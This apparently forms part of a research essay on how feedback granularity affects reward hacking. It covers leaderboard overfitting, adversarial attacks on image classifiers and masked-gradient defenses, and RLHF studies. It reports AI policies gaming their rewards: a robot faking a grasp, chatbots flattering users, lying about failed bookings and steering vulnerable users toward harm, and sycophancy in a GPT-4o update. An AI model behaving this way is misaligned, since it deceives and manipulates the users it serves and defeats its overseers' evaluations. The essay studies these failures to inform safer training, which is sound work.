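The leaderboard gave companies users' prompts as well as scores, and companies could use the prompts as training data. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of leaderboard data in a training mixture from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Companies would keep this advantage if the leaderboard withheld scores but still shared prompts.

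Selection inflates the top score on any leaderboard with many entrants, even without private tests. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks. Correcting for it changed the leader's score by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, which can be enough to put its lead in doubt.

### The price of an error in an image classifier

In the leaderboard examples, the answers were right and the false gains came from the limited number of questions. Image classifiers' own errors are closer to a judge's blind spots. A small change to a photograph, often too faint for a person to notice, can make a classifier label it wrongly. Since researchers began studying these errors, they have compared how hard the errors are to find when the classifier reveals more or less information.

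Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, tested a classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection. For each photograph, they picked a wrong label at random and counted the queries needed to make the classifier output it. They could change each pixel value by at most 5% of its range.

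| What the classifier revealed | Photographs given the chosen wrong label | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding everything except the label made finding an error more than 200 times as expensive. At $2.40 per thousand queries, the price one commercial image service charged at the time, the median cost would rise from about $28 to about $6,500. The search still succeeded for nine photographs in ten.

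A searcher who has the classifier's gradient doesn't need to estimate it from queries. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps per search, depending on how long the search took to settle.

Better search methods soon reduced the number of queries an attacker needed when a classifier revealed only labels. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, to produce a chosen wrong label with changes about as small as those from gradient-based methods. On ImageNet, it matched those methods after 10,000 to 15,000 queries when any wrong label would do, but 25,000 were not enough for a chosen label. With a chosen label, the median image still had a largest pixel change of 9.1% of the range after 20,000 queries,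 above the 5% that Ilyas and colleagues had allowed. Chen and colleagues estimated that an unnoticeable change in this hardest case takes tens of thousands of queries. The two studies used different classifiers and measures, so the drop from 2.7 million queries is only approximate.

Recent papers describe a similar gap with fewer queries. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the strongest searches need dozens of queries when the classifier shows its scores and thousands when it shows only labels. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (2026) gives a higher figure for label-only searches, often up to tens of thousands of very similar queries.

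### Hiding the gradient and removing the errors

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2018, all meant to protect a classifier from an attacker with full access to it. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which leave the attacker no useful gradient to follow. Some of these defenses included a step with no derivative, some added randomness, and others passed the image through so many stages of computation that the gradient vanished or became enormous.

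Earlier searches had failed because the gradient was missing, and their failure looked like robustness. When Athalye and colleagues adapted their searches to each defense, they overcame six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. Accuracy on the altered images fell to 0% for four of the protected classifiers, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the last. The other two defenses trained the classifier on altered images with the correct labels, and the stronger one kept 47% accuracy.

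Chen and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments on handwritten digits, using an attack that relies only on the classifier's labels. They set the same limit on pixel changes for each classifier. Against one whose defense masks the gradient, the attack succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. Against one trained on altered images, it succeeded on only 11% with 50,000 queries, and a gradient-based attack succeeded on 7.4%. Training on the errors had removed many of them, while masking the gradient had mainly hindered attacks that use it.

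Researchers still run into this problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that masked gradients made a newer defense's original evaluation untrustworthy, and that two existing tests would have revealed this. Masking can also happen by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), classifiers trained on voting data became so confident that numerical rounding turned some gradients into exact zeros. This made the classifiers look more robust than they were until the researchers changed how they computed the gradient.

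A developer who tests a judge could make the same mistake. If training through a differentiable scorer reveals no exploits, the scorer may have few blind spots, or its gradient may be a poor guide to them. Athalye and colleagues count it as a warning sign when a search without the gradient does better than one with it, and that sign applies here too.

### From a searcher to a trained policy

Evidence from both fields supports part of the argument about smooth feedback. Errors take more attempts to find when reports are coarser, sometimes hundreds of times more. But the errors remain, and better search methods can reduce the number of extra attempts. A developer who rounds a judge's ratings to yes or no should expect the same.

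The most important limit to the comparison with training is that a team in a competition has its own training data, while a policy in reinforcement learning has only the judge's rewards to learn from. The team uses the leaderboard mainly to check its progress, so the Ladder can withhold nearly all feedback without doing much harm. With a margin of one point, the Ladder would show about a hundred new scores over an entire competition, whereas GRPO needs rewards that differ within each of many groups.

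Ilyas and colleagues directed every query at a single photograph and a single wrong label. A policy in training isn't deliberately looking for errors. Its outputs cover thousands of prompts, and most rewards may go to honest work. Query counts from a deliberate search may therefore understate how many verdicts a policy needs to reach a rare exploit.

But a policy gets many verdicts during training. Each of Lyu and colleagues' short runs on mathematics problems used 76,800 verdicts, more than current search methods need to find an error in an image classifier that reveals only labels. A run of 2,000 steps with 512 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt would use about 16 million. The owner of a public classifier can limit queries or block a user who sends many similar images, but a developer training a policy deliberately sends the judge many similar outputs, because the policy learns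 from comparing them.

The figures for image classifiers also come from searches that start with photographs the classifier labels correctly, so the searcher has to find every error. A judge may already accept many of a policy's wrong answers before training, as the judges in Wang's study did, so the policy may not have to search at all.

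## Human raters and thumbs-up buttons

People who evaluate AI systems often give less information than an image classifier that shows only its labels. Chatbot users press thumbs-up, thumbs-down or, most of the time, nothing, and a paid rater may say only which of two outputs is better. If coarse feedback kept AI systems from finding an overseer's blind spots, policies trained on these judgments should rarely exploit those blind spots.

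### The hand in front of the ball

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which came closer to the goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth without changing the two-way choice they made.

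Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, trace such errors to the rater's false beliefs. In their model, a behavior $\xi$ has features, such as "the hand holds the ball", with true strengths $\lambda_k(\xi)$. The rater sees only an observation $o$, such as a video, and believes that the strengths are $\epsilon_k(o)$. If the rater values feature $k$ at $R_k$, the behavior's true worth and the rater's evaluation are

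$$G(\xi) = \sum_k \lambda_k(\xi)\, R_k, \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_k \epsilon_k(o)\, R_k.$$

Suppose the rater values a grasp at 1 and everything else at 0. A hand in front of the ball is worth 0, but the rater mistakes it for a grasp and scores it 1. Asking for a verdict instead of a number doesn't correct the false belief. Lang and Forré propose, so far only in theory, that developers model what the rater believes and credit the approval to the grasp the rater thought had happened.

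### From choices to a graded reward

The robot never learned from the raters' choices directly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the step in between. A neural network learns a reward $\hat r$ for each moment of behavior, on the assumption that people choose clip 1 over clip 2 with probability

$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}},$$

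where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sums of $\hat r$ over the two clips. The program adjusts $\hat r$ until the formula predicts people's actual choices as well as possible. If people prefer one clip to another 90% of the time, the sums should differ by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. If they prefer it 60% of the time, the difference should be about 0.4. (The researchers also allowed for some random answers, which this example ignores.)

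Each choice carries about one bit of information, but $\hat r$ can take any value, and the program can compute it for behavior that no person has seen. The policy therefore received a graded, dense reward, although its overseers had only picked between clips. In these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's behavior. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make, while the policy practiced for the equivalent of about 70 hours.

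Discussions of smooth feedback often leave out this conversion. A reward model fitted to yes-or-no feedback restores, partly by guesswork, the ranking among failures that such feedback was supposed to remove. Blind spots can then come from the human raters, as with the robot hand, or from the model that imitates them.

Christiano and colleagues also found an example of the other kind. They had a program make all the choices at the start of training, based on the true score, so human error played no part. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endlessly repeating rallies. The early choices covered only early behavior, so $\hat r$ captured only part of the true reward. Collecting choices throughout training worked much better.

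With 1,400 choices made by the program, policies trained on the fitted reward $\hat r$ did slightly better on average on the robotics tasks than policies trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that $\hat r$ rewarded behavior that usually comes before success. Removing the smoothness would have removed this benefit too.

### A susceptible minority

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on users' approval leads to manipulation. They mainly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small public model with safety training, and built four settings in which they expected problems.

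| Setting | Situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | A user wants support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, which the user can't see | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user toward it |
| Politics | A user hints at a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

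Language models played the users, and each round of training had four steps.

1. The policy talks with the simulated users.
2. A language model takes each user's point of view and rates the replies from 1 to 10. The program averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The program discards the rest.
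4. A method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) makes replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely. It doesn't need two replies to the same message.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model had behaved well in nearly every case. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar behavior.

The thumbs in this study were less coarse than real ones. They came from ranking fine-grained ratings, so the cutoff for a thumbs-up rose as the policy improved. A reply rated 6 might earn a thumbs-up in the first round, while a later round might require an 8. Training could therefore reward a series of small steps toward manipulation, which a fixed standard would not. Williams and colleagues chose this method because language models were bad at giving sparse thumbs when asked. The study shows that two-valued labels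 don't prevent exploitation, though its labels were derived from a graded scale.

In the therapy setting, they then made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement could win their approval, while the other users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harm with them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. The selection step may help explain this, because if 2% of conversations involve gameable users and all of those conversations reach the top sixteenth, they make up 32% of the thumbs-up examples.

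Gameable users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the policy could also identify them by arbitrary cues. In tests where half the users were gameable, it learned to target them even when their profiles differed from other users' only in favorite color. When users' opening messages were identical, it relied on what they said next and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

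An average over all users can hide this behavior. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often barely changed after training, and with 2% gameable users they didn't change at all. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but reduced the harm only a little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the policy stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, which the filter often missed. Yes-or-no filters and one that rated harm from 1 to 5 each had some success, and none was clearly best.

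The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting users who took the harmful action then had a good experience. Williams and colleagues meant to show that such manipulation can emerge, and did not estimate how often it does. Their study did not involve real users, but later work does.

### A heart emoji as a reward

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reactions from people talking to Meta's chatbot, who mark about one reply in 1,000 with a heart. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter policy on this prediction along with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

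Hearts were so rare that the researchers raised their share of the training examples to 10%. This also makes the reward more sensitive to small differences in how likely users are to give a heart. A well-fitted model would give about 0.10 to a reply that one user in 1,000 would mark with a heart, and about 0.36 to one that five in 1,000 would mark, although a single user's verdict could hardly reveal that difference.

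In live tests with at least a million prompts per version, hearts became 9.7% more common when training gave predicted hearts a small weight and 28% more common with a larger weight. Replies also became more cheerful. When the weight was too large, the policy repeatedly ended its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use the heart to end a conversation warmly, so farewells predict hearts well. Han and colleagues claim in their introduction that the training maintained helpfulness and safety, but in their results both scores fell, and helpfulness fell further at the larger weight than at the smaller one.

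The reward model had looked reliable beforehand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts. But nobody had trained those versions to earn hearts, so the correlation was little evidence of how accurately the model would score replies from a policy trained to raise its score. Users did give more hearts in the live tests, so the policy did more than exploit errors in the reward model, but the other two measures got worse.

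*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports similar problems with models that predict a thumbs-up for commercial chatbots. Users tend to skip the button after a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so the predictor favors long answers over questions. They also press it when saying goodbye, which rewards flattery. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using these predictors as a direct reward and used them only to help rank finished candidates. Even an accurate record of users' approval can be a bad guide. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a real user who praised a model for answers that broke its safety rules.

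### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended and changed its standing instructions. The next day, it began restoring the previous version.

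In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI explains that it gave too much weight to short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down and, among other changes, altered how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that the users' feedback had probably increased the shift toward flattery.

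Neither account reports a version trained without the thumbs ratings, so we can't tell how much they contributed. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it turned the ratings into a reward. Reinforcement learning requires scores for new replies that no user has rated, so OpenAI presumably used a model to predict users' reactions, as Meta did. If so, OpenAI's policy also received a graded reward.

The checks before release had a related weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users and tracked, among other things, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had used in training. These users seemed to like the new version and the other evaluations looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called that decision wrong. It promised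 to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the numbers look good.

### Asking the expert again

If a reward model fails because the policy has moved beyond the reward model's training examples, a developer can collect new judgments and update it. Ye and Benton tested this approach in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026). A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories, and a larger one, Claude Haiku 4.5, planned experiments for AI safety research. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, writing detailed comments and giving a score. Since expert judgments are expensive, a proxy judge built from the same model as the policy supplied the rewards during training.

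In one version, Ye and Benton improved the proxy by rewriting its grading rubric. They trained the policy for 50 steps at a time and asked the expert to score about 100 new outputs after each block. If the scores had clearly fallen, they stopped training promptly, because over-optimization was hard to reverse, then collected fresh comments and revised the rubric. In another version, they fine-tuned the proxy on new expert comments at fixed intervals, without waiting for the scores to fall.

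The measure of success was the share of the possible improvement that each method recovered. Training directly on the expert's scores, which took roughly 100,000 judgments, counts as 100%.

| Proxy judge | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| New rubrics in its instructions | up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert judgments | about 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
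| Fine-tuned on new expert comments | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Rewriting the rubric helped with stories, mostly in the first round, but didn't help with research plans. Fine-tuning worked much better for both, and the proxy gave graded rewards throughout. A developer can therefore recover the full improvement with a smooth reward from an imperfect judge, as long as the developer keeps training the judge on new outputs.

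However, new judgments alone weren't enough. When Ye and Benton trained the story proxy only on the expert's scores, the policy over-optimized within 200 steps after every update. Training the proxy only on the expert's comments worked about as well as using both. The comments probably helped because they included the reasons a story was good, which otherwise had to be inferred from the scores.

Ye and Benton didn't try yes-or-no rewards, so their experiments can't show whether updating a judge works better than making its feedback coarser. Their analysis of a single small training step gives a reason to think it might. If training changes each output's probability in proportion to its advantage under the proxy, $A_{\text{proxy}}$, the average expert reward changes by about

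$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}\, A_{\text{proxy}}\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The expert's reward rises if the two judges' preferences among answers to the same prompt are positively correlated. The number of levels doesn't appear in the formula. Rounding the proxy's scores would help only if the differences it removed were mostly errors, while updating the proxy can correct errors of any size. The estimate is rough, though. In later rounds with new rubrics, the expert's scores sometimes fell even when the correlation was positive.

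The results come from two tasks, with one or two runs per method. The expert also served as the gold measure, so the recovery figures would include any gains from exploiting the expert's blind spots. Updating a proxy can bring it closer to the expert but can't correct the expert's own errors. If the raters in 2017 had kept judging the robot hand without the white lines, they would have repeated the same mistake.
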